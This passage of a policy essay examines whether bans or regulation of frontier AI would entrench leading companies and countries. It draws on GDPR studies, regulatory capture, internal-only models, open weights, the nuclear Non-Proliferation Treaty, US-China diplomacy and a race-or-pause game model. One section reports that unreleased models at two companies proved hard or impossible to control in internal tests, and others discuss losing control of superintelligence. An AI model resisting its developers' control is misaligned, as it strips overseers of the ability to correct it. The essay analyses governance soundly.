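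The Sanders-Casar bill would do nearly the opposite, at least at first. It would forbid anyone to possess a model with a precursor trait, which would take away the leaders' best products and might leave a company with a weaker model holding the best legal one. Aguirre's wording lets developers build freely if they expect to stay well below the frontier, so it acts as a ceiling somewhat below the leader's position. The Statement on Superintelligence also sets a ceiling, but it is so high that it might not affect any company's ranking for years. If superintelligence began at 200 in the example, the leader would reach the ceiling after ten years and the follower after twelve.

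The data center moratorium would stop new construction, but a company with many finished data centers could keep using them. A startup without any would have to rent from companies that already have them, some of which are its competitors. Capping the computing power any one company could use for training would treat newcomers better, though Congress would then have to measure use as well as construction.

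A ceiling only partly answers the objection. It can equalise what models can do, but the leader still has its customers, brand and cash. The leader would also save the money it had planned to spend on the next training run. Francesco Bianchi, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, has remarked that a request to freeze the status quo is convenient for a market leader, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause*. But a leader that can't improve its model has less to justify its prices once several rivals match it.

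The ceiling also creates a safety problem. If a model at 100 is already dangerous, letting followers catch up means five companies instead of one have a dangerous model, and the risk may depend mostly on the least careful of them. People who want to spread power widely and people who want as few dangerous models as possible can both support a ceiling, but they will disagree about where to put it.

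### The cost of complying

The second way that rules can entrench leaders is through the cost of compliance, which has little to do with capability. Suppose that complying with a law costs a company $20 million a year for testing, lawyers and paperwork, whatever its size. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but 40% for one with revenue of $50 million, which would probably put the smaller company out of business.

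A simple ban does little to favour the companies already ahead, because complying with it takes little legal work. Rules that let companies continue under certain conditions are more expensive to comply with, as are the inspections needed to enforce a ban. For example, the draft agreement would require monitoring of any cluster bigger than 16 H100s, and many universities and small companies own more chips than that.

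Legislators can protect startups by exempting small companies. If the law in the example covered only companies with revenue above $500 million, the heaviest burden would be 4% of revenue instead of 40%. A company just over the threshold would still pay forty times as large a share of its revenue as the leader, so companies approaching the threshold might put off growing past it.

The burden of testing also depends on what a company is trying to do. A company that can afford, say, $400 million to train a leading model can usually find another $20 million for tests. The training cost is what keeps most companies away from the frontier. Testing would be a far heavier burden if the law also covered companies that adapt someone else's model or train small ones cheaply, since they may spend less than $20 million on the whole project.

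### What happened after the GDPR

Economists have used the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018, to measure how a broad new rule affects competition. The law covers any company, wherever it is based, that processes the personal data of people in the EU, and fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the vendors that websites use for services such as advertising, hosting and counting visitors. They sampled more than 27,000 sites from the 2,000 most popular in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited each site through a VPN, so that they appeared to be in France, and used software to record which vendors' servers the browser contacted.

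One week after the law took effect, the number of links between websites and vendors had fallen by 15%, with three quarters of the fall coming within two days of the deadline. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors than the small ones, so market concentration, a measure of how much of the business a few vendors have, rose by 17%. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook accounted for the increase.

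Concentration rose whether or not a site asked its visitors for consent, so the websites themselves were rejecting small vendors. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have thought large vendors did their job better or complied better, and so posed less legal risk. Something similar could easily happen with AI. A hospital that worries about being sued over its software might choose the best-known supplier even if a smaller one complied just as well.

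By the end of 2018, the number of links and the overall level of concentration had returned to where they were before the law. But in advertising, which regulators had been watching most closely, concentration rose by 25.3% in the first week and was still 6.3% higher at the end of the year.

The number of vendors may have recovered because websites relaxed once they saw that nobody was enforcing the rules. Regulators issued few fines in 2018, and none in this industry until the end of 2020. A strictly enforced law might have had a longer effect. Websites had also been adding vendors for more than a decade, so even after the recovery, the number could still be lower than it would have been without the law. Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group to check this, so they put more weight on their short-run figures.

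*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that the market for web technology became more concentrated. Websites aimed at people outside the EU also reduced the number of vendors they used, although the law did not apply to them. A strict rule in one large market can evidently change an industry well beyond that market.

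Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found much larger effects in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, a study of 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. They assume that a developer launches an app if its expected revenue is greater than the cost of making it. A developer would launch an app that costs $10,000 to make and is expected to earn $12,000, but not if a privacy law raises the cost to $12,000 and cuts the expected revenue to $11,000. Developers of existing apps have already paid most of the cost, but they may withdraw an app that earns too little to be worth updating.

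When the law took effect, more than a third of the available apps left the store, and the rate at which new ones entered fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year of launch fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. Regulation may therefore entrench a leading company by deterring people from founding the one that would have overtaken it.

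The researchers also estimate that consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps. This estimate is much less certain than the counts, because it comes from a long-run model that assumes entry stays low, and the data end about 17 months after the law took effect.

Even the counts may be too high. Kollnig and Binns (2022) point out in *Response* that the study has no control group of apps unaffected by the law, and they think other factors may better explain why apps disappeared from the store. Such a group would be hard to find because the GDPR applies to companies everywhere. The original researchers' survey of 650 German app developers is some evidence that the law had an effect, whatever its size. The survey covered only developers who had survived. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not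 to launch an app they had developed.

The GDPR sets conditions on how companies may use personal data, such as getting consent and keeping the data secure, so it is far more like licensing or compulsory testing than a ban. The best measurements of entrenchment therefore concern the kind of policy that opponents of a ban usually recommend in its place. The objection that a ban would protect the leading companies also applies to licensing, and the evidence for it is stronger there.

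It is uncertain how far these results apply to AI. The GDPR affected millions of apps and websites run by companies of every size, while a law on frontier models might affect ten companies. A law that exempted small developers would also spare the kind of company the GDPR hurt most. But even a narrow law could influence customers who have never read it, as the GDPR did outside Europe.

### Regulatory capture

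Regulatory capture means that a regulated industry shapes its rules to serve itself. In *Anthropic Armageddon*, a July 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner, the technology and regulatory adviser Eric Miller accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of attempting it. Amodei had proposed letting the federal government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Miller argued that only rich companies could afford the tests, that a ten-person startup could not manage the paperwork, and that restrictions on open models would push their users towards companies like Anthropic. He compared the proposal to letting the inventors of a drug design the approval process for cheap copies of it.

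Amodei answered this kind of charge that summer in a reply on X to the investor Gavin Baker. He said Anthropic tried hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. The tests it supported were stricter for frontier models than for others. It also favoured a version of the petition Pacing the Frontier that would hold back only the very best models and leave those catching up alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the petition's signatories include several OpenAI researchers.

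On the invented scale, if this cut the leader's yearly gain from 10 points to 5 while the follower still gained 10, the follower would catch up in four years. If the law worked like that, Miller's comparison with drugs would be wrong, because the makers of the cheap copies would face easier tests. He would be right if everyone faced the same tests, or if regulators came to count models a year or two behind as "frontier".

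California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly what 30,000 chips can do in 100 days. Its heaviest duties fall on those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. Amodei gave the law as an example, saying that it completely exempts companies below the $500 million threshold. That is slightly overstated, because a smaller company that trained such a model would still have some duties, including reporting serious safety incidents. Very few small companies could afford a run that size, so for now almost all are exempt in practice. That may change as computing gets cheaper, unless legislators raise the compute threshold.

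SB 53 is therefore decent evidence for Amodei's view of who bears the burden of regulation. It doesn't settle why a company would support a rule, but the motive may not matter much. A rule can be good for everyone even if a company wants it for selfish reasons, as with DuPont and CFCs, and it can keep out competitors even if the company is sincere. It is more useful to ask how a rule's text would affect a company that is two years behind.

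Capture can also happen after a law has passed. An agency that examines frontier models needs people who understand them, and most of those people work for a few companies. If staff hired from those companies base the official tests on the methods they used there, the companies will pass easily, while a rival with a different approach will have to start again. An exemption in the law won't protect a challenger from this once it has grown too large to qualify.

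An influential industry does not always want more rules. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* lists "co-opting political processes" among the ways large technology companies consolidate their power, along with locking in customers and bending the law. Amodei said in his post that six months earlier, most of the industry had wanted to override all state regulation with no apparent federal replacement. If companies get the law they want, weak rules seem at least as likely as rules that keep out startups.

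He also argued more broadly that fair institutions can spread power. Courts may seem stuffy and elitist, he wrote, but they protect vulnerable people better than a mob would. This is a reasonable defence of regulation in general, but a weaker defence of the kind of agency his critics have in mind, which depends on the companies it regulates for its expertise.

### Models that stay inside the company

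A ban on release may be the rule that most helps the companies already ahead, though it can look like a modest compromise because it keeps dangerous models from the public and lets research continue. Suppose the law forbids releasing any model that scores above 100 on a capability scale but doesn't restrict building them. After two years, the leader has a model at 120 that only its own staff can use, and the follower has reached 100. Customers can buy equally capable models from both companies, but the leader has a better tool for building its next one.

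Companies already work partly in this way. In August 2026 Anthropic described a system it called Model 2 and said it had no current plans to release it. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used Model 2 and another model "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it regularly trains experimental versions it doesn't mean to release. Model 2 was noticeably better than its other models, but the improvement was smaller than an earlier jump that year.

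By November the difference between internal and public models seemed larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. They said both companies had models far more powerful than those they had released, and that these were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

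Whether the leading companies become entrenched depends heavily on whether they stop training models or only stop releasing them. Followers could catch up if the leaders stopped training, but if the leaders kept training without releasing, followers would fall behind without knowing by how much. They also couldn't use distillation to catch up, because only a model's owner can generate outputs from it before release. For example, only Anthropic's staff could use Model 2 to generate data.

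Mills reports that some people see a middle course, in which the companies keep the models to themselves but offer products built on them for fields such as science and mathematics. The companies would then decide which hospitals, laboratories and businesses benefited from the best AI in the world. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously but objects to letting a handful of private companies decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier. He proposes a well-funded research commons instead, though he does not support openness at all costs.

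In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of its GPT-5.6 model, after a similar directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that limiting access to the most advanced American models put the country's strategy at risk. OpenAI then released its model in stages. A staged release gives some customers a head start, so somebody has to choose who gets access first.

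Keeping a model internal is also expensive. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model it can't sell can benefit only by using it itself, and cheaper rivals can take its customers. A release ban might therefore hurt a leader's profits while increasing its technical lead. The follower would win if the leader ran out of money, but a company with $20 billion in revenue can wait a long time.

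The safety case for internal-only models is not strong either. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The July break-in at Hugging Face involved an internal model, and the company's staff would be the only people able to notice the next one. A rule covering training or internal use avoids both problems, which is one of the better arguments for a ban over milder controls on releases.

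### Open-weight developers

Open-weight models make it hardest to design a ban that doesn't favour the leading companies. Their developers are mostly followers, so a ban on models more capable than today's best would leave them room to improve. But a law aimed at dangerous models will usually require things that only a closed company can do, such as withdrawing a model when a regulator asks. Applying the same rule to both kinds of developer would put the open ones out of business, while giving the closed ones some extra work.

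A ban would remove much of the pressure on the leading companies' prices. Startups have turned to cheap Chinese models that anyone can download and adapt, and the entrepreneur Flo Crivello told NPR that every founder he knew in AI had switched or was thinking about it. Costs affect large companies too. Uber's chief executive said the company had used up a year's AI budget in a quarter.

Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026) reports that when politicians in Washington proposed banning Chinese models, entrepreneurs and investors resisted because they feared a ban would give Anthropic and OpenAI more power. Many of them would like an American open model as good as the Chinese ones. Poolside, a model developer worth $12 billion, has reorganised entirely around open models. Newcomer's *Soaring Costs Prompt Fresh Interest* reports that Poolside's co-chief executive, Eiso Kant,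 compares the power of the top three model companies to that of a few firms controlling the electricity grid. Kant has an obvious interest in saying so, as Amodei has in arguing the opposite.

Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, expects the leading AI companies to use fear to protect their profits. According to The Executive Brief, he wrote that if they can frighten people into forbidding open weights, the natural next step is to allow only "trusted developers". Licensing under the Sanders-Casar bill could have the same result even if no company planned it, because an official who has to answer for a disaster will prefer to approve a company that can switch its model off.

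Supporters of a ban can't solve this by exempting open-weight models. If a capability is too dangerous for a company to offer through a closed model, releasing it in an open-weight model is worse, and an exemption would let anyone escape the ban by publishing their model's weights.

A delay might be a partial answer. A law could allow the release of weights once comparable closed models had been in use for a year or two without serious harm. This would help somewhat with hacking, since companies could use the closed models to find and fix flaws in their software before criminals could download the weights. It would help much less with biological weapons, because a population can't fix its vulnerability to a new virus in a year. The law would also keep open developers behind, which would mildly entrench the companies already ahead.

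Amodei supports testing open-weight models as they approach the frontier, and says the right rules would leave room for them. He also doubts that they do much to spread power. Anyone can download the weights, he argues, but running a large model for many users takes a lot of compute, so power shifts to whoever has the most chips, which is roughly the frontier companies again. This argument is fair but incomplete. A hospital that runs an open model on rented chips still depends on the owner of the chips. But it can move to another owner and keep the same model, whereas a customer of a closed model who switches provider has to change models too.

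A ban cannot both treat open and closed developers equally and keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation. Its supporters have to say at what level of capability they would give up openness, and accept that closed companies gain above that level.

### Concentration without a ban

Supporters of a ban can reply that an unrestricted race also concentrates power, perhaps more than any ban would. Plenty of people who aren't campaigning for a ban agree that such a race concentrates power. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects the commercial AI industry to become less competitive over time because the supply chain and the economics of building ever larger models favour established companies. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* observes that the belief in "bigger is better" suits the large technology companies, which control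 most of the necessary compute and data. Amodei thinks that AI tends to concentrate power for reasons unrelated to regulation.

*To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders of general-purpose models, which startups pay to use in their own products. The three companies also make and invest in applications, so a startup can end up competing with the supplier that controls the price, speed and quality of what it buys.

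The reply that a freeze stops the leader from pulling further ahead is very strong if the race ends in an intelligence explosion. A company whose AI improves itself faster than anyone else's could gain 50 points in a year when its rivals gained 10, widening a 20-point gap to 60, and no startup would catch up by charging less. Rivals would be better off with a freeze that kept the gap at 20. People who expect steadier progress have less reason to accept the freeze, because they think followers would otherwise have kept up or even caught up. Much of the disagreement about entrenchment is therefore about how AI will develop, and people's views on that tend to shape their forecasts of both extinction and market shares.

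The reply doesn't show that a ban is the best way to spread power, and critics of concentration mostly recommend other measures. Ramzanali and Wheeler would forbid model providers from discriminating unfairly against the startups that depend on them, and CSET wants the government to promote competition. Legislators could adopt both measures with or without a ban. The measures would be especially useful alongside a ban like the one in the draft international agreement, under which the leading companies would keep models that nobody else could lawfully build. Requiring those companies to sell their rivals access on fair terms would take away some of the power the models give them.

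## Whether a ban favours the states already ahead

Whether a ban favours the states already ahead depends on which countries join it. If the United States alone banned frontier training, Chinese developers, who are six to 12 months behind, could catch up within about a year and then take the lead. If every country stopped on the same day, the United States would keep its lead, and the other countries would have signed a treaty protecting it. American politicians usually raise the danger of stopping alone, while governments that are behind have more reason to resent a worldwide freeze. These objections apply to different bans, so it matters which kind a critic has in mind.

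States also differ from companies in that no one can legally bind them against their will. A worldwide ban therefore has to offer countries that are behind in AI something in return for their consent. The longest-running attempt at such a bargain is a treaty on nuclear weapons.

### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which limits the group to five: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and Article VI commits every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending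 the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no date for disarmament and appoints no one to judge whether a country is negotiating in good faith. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must also conclude such negotiations, but the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises still have their weapons. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mainly because Washington and Moscow scrapped much of what they had built during the Cold War, but China's arsenal is growing.

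India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and has been the most persistent critic of its unequal rules. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be India's foreign minister, called them "nuclear apartheid". China tested its first bomb in 1964 and India in 1974, so of the two, only China met the treaty's cut-off date for recognition as a nuclear power. Israel and Pakistan also stayed out of the treaty and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

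The countries without nuclear weapons once had some leverage, because the NPT was due to run for only 25 years and they could threaten to let it lapse if the five recognised nuclear states didn't disarm. They gave up that leverage in 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. Frustration with the five helped to produce the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 countries voted to adopt in 2017. It is fairer than the NPT because it forbids nuclear weapons to all its members. More than 70 countries have joined, but none of the nine with nuclear weapons have, and the treaty has not removed any warheads.

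The NPT's defenders point to the countries that never built a bomb. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining the treaty in 1991. Some of this restraint would have happened anyway, since governments that didn't want a bomb gave up little by signing, and American security guarantees persuaded others that they didn't need one. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

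The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal, but it has probably made the world safer. Most countries were never going to overtake the superpowers, and they gained a good deal from knowing that their neighbours weren't building bombs. In exchange, they accepted that five distant or powerful states could keep theirs.

### What a worldwide AI ban would preserve

The five nuclear-weapon states already had the weapons that the NPT denied to everyone else. Nobody is known to have built superintelligence, so a ban on it could apply equally to every country from the start. Yudkowsky and Soares insist on treaties that stop governments as well as companies from building it, so that no state would be exempt as the five are under the NPT.

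Like companies, states would still be unequal under a ban, but only below the forbidden level. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, the United States would keep the best models and a large stock of chips, while a limit set above today's frontier would let China catch up.

For most countries, whether a ban favours the leading states matters less than it first appears. Brazil and Kenya have no frontier developer whose progress a ban would stop, and they would suffer from a loss of control over AI just as much as the country that caused it. They would probably object over access to existing models, which a treaty could guarantee, much as the NPT does for civilian nuclear technology. China is the hard case because it is close enough to the leader to hope to overtake it.

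### How Washington and Beijing answered

Both governments had to respond in September 2026, after Amodei published his plan for a coordinated slowdown on the 12th. Their responses show how each would probably react to a stricter proposal, such as a ban.

Trump answered the next day during a golf tournament in Ireland. According to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he explained that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He said some guardrails were possible but named none, and blamed "negative forces" for warning about "things that won't happen". House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted some safety measures, as long as the country kept its lead.

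On 26 September, just after a summit with President Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Al Jazeera story *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He ruled out cooperating with China on AI, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He also compared fears about AI to climate change, which he regards as a hoax.

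The United States' lead is a good reason not to stop alone, but a weaker reason to refuse a pause that China would also obey, because that pause would leave the United States in front. Trump might still refuse if he expected the lead to grow or China to cheat. But his refusal depends at least as much on his belief that the danger is invented, because if he sees no danger, he has no reason to accept any pause.

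Chinese officials and state media objected that the plan would hold China back. An editorial in the state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* attributed the phrase to Beijing itself, but the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said more mildly that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The commerce ministry was harsher, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

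In his essay, Amodei wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, but also that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop Chinese companies from renting such chips abroad. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told ABC News that Beijing would naturally ask, if the United States wants help with safety while restricting China's access to compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

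Amodei's defenders can reply that a lead makes slowing down possible, since a country that is barely ahead can't ease off without risking being overtaken. That is a sensible argument to make to Americans, but it offers China very little. China would have to accept both a slower pace and the chip controls, and would get only a reduction in a risk that its government may not consider large.

Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that European governments also said halting AI was not an option.

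The two rivals have nevertheless agreed on smaller measures. At the September summit they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence (SI)" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", so his administration now uses "superintelligence" for the whole technology. Negotiators of a ban on superintelligence would first have to agree on what the term covers.

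Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In speeches at the summit, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

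China has not said whether it would join a pause. On 8 December a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry about Amodei's latest position, that he opposed a pause by American companies alone but would support a global one that included China and that inspectors could verify. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, neither accepted nor rejected the idea, and said China supported detailed talks on AI safety at the United Nations, according to Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026). Her reply could be a polite way of avoiding the question, but it is less hostile than the September statements.

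### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Critics of a moratorium often argue that each country will race whatever the other does, which would make the race a prisoner's dilemma. The scores in the table below are invented. Each pair gives the value of an outcome to the United States and then to China, and higher is better.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
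| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China pauses, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 2. Each would get 3 if both paused, but neither can reach that outcome alone, and neither can trust the other's promise to pause because each would gain by breaking it.

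An outside penalty could change this. If sanctions took 2 points from any country that raced, racing would score 2 against a rival that paused and 0 against one that raced. Pausing would then be better in both cases. But someone would have to detect the racing and be strong enough to punish it, which would be difficult when the offender is a superpower.

The score of 4 for racing alone also depends on the prize being worth the added risk of disaster. A government that thought the risk was too great would prefer a joint pause and score racing alone lower.

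### When pausing is in a state's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues worked out how serious the risk would have to be. They were answering critics such as the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that expects a one-sided moratorium to give China an enormous advantage. Co-author Aguirre's institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, so the paper comes partly from people who campaign for a prohibition, but its mathematics is simple enough to check.

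Two countries each choose once, at the same time, whether to race or pause. If neither country loses control of superintelligence, the winner scores 1 and the loser scores 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. When W is 1, the winner takes everything. If either country loses control, both score −C, so C measures how bad that would be relative to how good winning would be. A country that pauses has no risk of losing control, while one that races and wins has a 15% risk.

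A country's expected score is then

p × [s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − p) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where p is its chance of winning, s is the chance that its own system is safe, and r is the chance that its rival's is. Racing makes s equal to 0.85 instead of 1 but raises p. How much it raises p depends on technological uncertainty, meaning how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. The paper's low setting for this is 0.1. With that setting and two evenly matched countries, a country that races against one that pauses wins about 82% of the time instead of 50%.

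Suppose that W is 1 and C is 3, so losing control is three times as bad as winning is good. A country that races alone and wins can expect 0.85 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.40. Multiplying by its 82% chance of winning gives 0.33, which is less than the 0.50 it would get from a joint pause. The same formula gives these scores for other values of C:

| C | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race |
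|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is below about 1.6, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each does best by copying the other, which is the stag hunt that Carlsmith describes. A joint pause is then stable if the countries trust each other, and a race is stable if they don't. Above about 8.9, pausing is better even against a country that races, because a second reckless competitor makes disaster more likely.

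A value of 1.6 is surprisingly low, because a government that thought extinction was twice as bad as world supremacy was good would want to pause, provided that it accepted the 15% risk and trusted its rival. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale. The figure is reasonable to try, but governments are unlikely to agree on it. If Trump puts the risk near zero, he won't want to pause even if C is high.

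A joint pause is also easier when the loser still gets something. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, a joint pause becomes stable once C passes about 0.8. Doubling the technological uncertainty has nearly the same effect, because cutting corners then does less to improve a country's chances. People who warn about superintelligence can therefore weaken their own case by describing it as a weapon that would let one country rule the world. That description raises W along with C, and governments may remember only the prospect of winning.

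### Why the state behind is harder to persuade

The results change when one country is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both paused, and C is 2. If the country behind races while the leader pauses, its chance of winning rises from 10% to 33% and its expected score from 0.10 to 0.18, so it races. The leader still scores higher by pausing (0.57) than by racing too (0.47), because it is likely to win anyway and racing would add danger for little gain. A joint pause becomes stable only when C passes about 3.7, more than twice the value for evenly matched countries.

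In this model, the leader is the easier country to persuade, because a pause preserves its 90% chance while the country behind gives up its best way of catching up. Trump, by contrast, treats leading as a reason not to stop. The model also makes Beijing's suspicion look fairly rational. Narrowing the gap, or promising the loser a share of the benefits, would do more to persuade China than further warnings about extinction, but it would be hard to persuade Washington to accept either.

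The paper's moratorium is also milder than a ban, because a country that pauses in the model can still win the race, as if it were developing superintelligence with perfect care. If everyone kept to a ban, nobody would win, and a country that cheated would have no competitor. With C at 3, the cheating country could expect a payoff of 0.40, on a scale where 0 is losing safely to the other side and 1 is winning. A country would therefore keep to the ban only if it valued a world without superintelligence at more than 0.40. A country content with its present position might easily value it that highly, but one that hopes to use AI to overtake a stronger rival might not.

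Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications in their model. The countries choose only once, although real governments could watch each other and respond. They have no middle option of racing more carefully. The model includes only two countries, and earlier work suggests that more competitors would make a pause harder to sustain. It also treats each country as a single rational actor, while an American president has to think about the next election.

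They argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, pointing to opinion polls, the Bletchley summit, new AI safety institutes and President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. This evidence is mixed at best. Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025, and he dismissed the danger again in September 2026. The model is still useful for showing that a race isn't inevitable, but it doesn't show whether the two governments are close to the point where they would stop.

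### The power to enforce

Even two governments that both wanted to pause would need a way to check on each other. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an August paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the institute's draft agreement, which includes monitored data centers and limits on research. Governments would also track the production of new chips and let other countries verify all of this.

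Whoever ran a system for tracking chips would gain power from it. The leading chip designers are American, most of the manufacturing is in Taiwan, and a single Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. This concentration makes new chips easy to track, but it also means that the United States and its allies would control the most effective punishment for breaking a ban, which is cutting off the supply of chips. China would have reason to doubt that anyone could do the same to the United States.

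Ideally, the equipment for monitoring a ban would tell training apart from ordinary use without revealing anything else. If governments don't trust it, Barnett expects them to either show inspectors everything their chips are doing or switch the chips off while a rival's inspectors watch. Full access would expose commercial and perhaps military secrets, while switching the chips off would give up the benefits of existing AI. Many states might also refuse to let inspectors into military data centres, where a secret project would be easiest to hide.

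Barnett thinks a small number of countries that refuse to take part might be manageable through diplomatic or economic pressure, "or the threat of force". Yudkowsky went further in a 2023 article for Time magazine, writing that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. There are precedents in attacks on nuclear sites. In 1981 Israel, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, bombed a reactor in Iraq, which was a member. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, also a member.

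Nobody could use force to impose an AI ban on the United States, China or Russia without risking a nuclear war. Force would work mostly against weaker countries, while the strongest ones would comply only for as long as they chose to. Enforcement could therefore be unequal even if the treaty applied equally to all its members.

Critics also worry about how officials would use this power at home. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, a page that accompanies their book. They argue that governments already have the authority to ban dangerous technologies and have used it on chemical weapons. They say one more ban would be "a drop in the bucket", and that treaties on nuclear arms did not lead to totalitarianism. They also argue that a ban need not be especially invasive now, because building a leading model takes so many specialised chips and so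 much electricity.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right about most people, who own nothing an inspector would want to see. The comparison with nuclear weapons is less reassuring for weaker states, given what happened to Iraq and Iran. It also doesn't cover AI researchers, who might have to explain their work to officials regularly. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their argument might stop holding, because if chips and methods keep improving, people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a consumer laptop in perhaps ten years. They propose stopping that improvement while it is still easy to control.

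### How the option could lapse

Barnett sets out in more detail how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He assumes only that they might later want to stop development, not that they should do so today. Most of what he describes would make a ban more intrusive before making it impossible.

Chips could spread too widely for anyone to find them. Smuggled chips leave few records, and a government that expected a ban might secretly stockpile chips before it began. Even if only a small share of chips were outside monitored sites, a hidden group big enough for one large training run could defeat the ban. Developers could also learn to spread a run across many groups of chips in different places, each too small to require monitoring. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller groups or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but both would put more ordinary users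 under surveillance.

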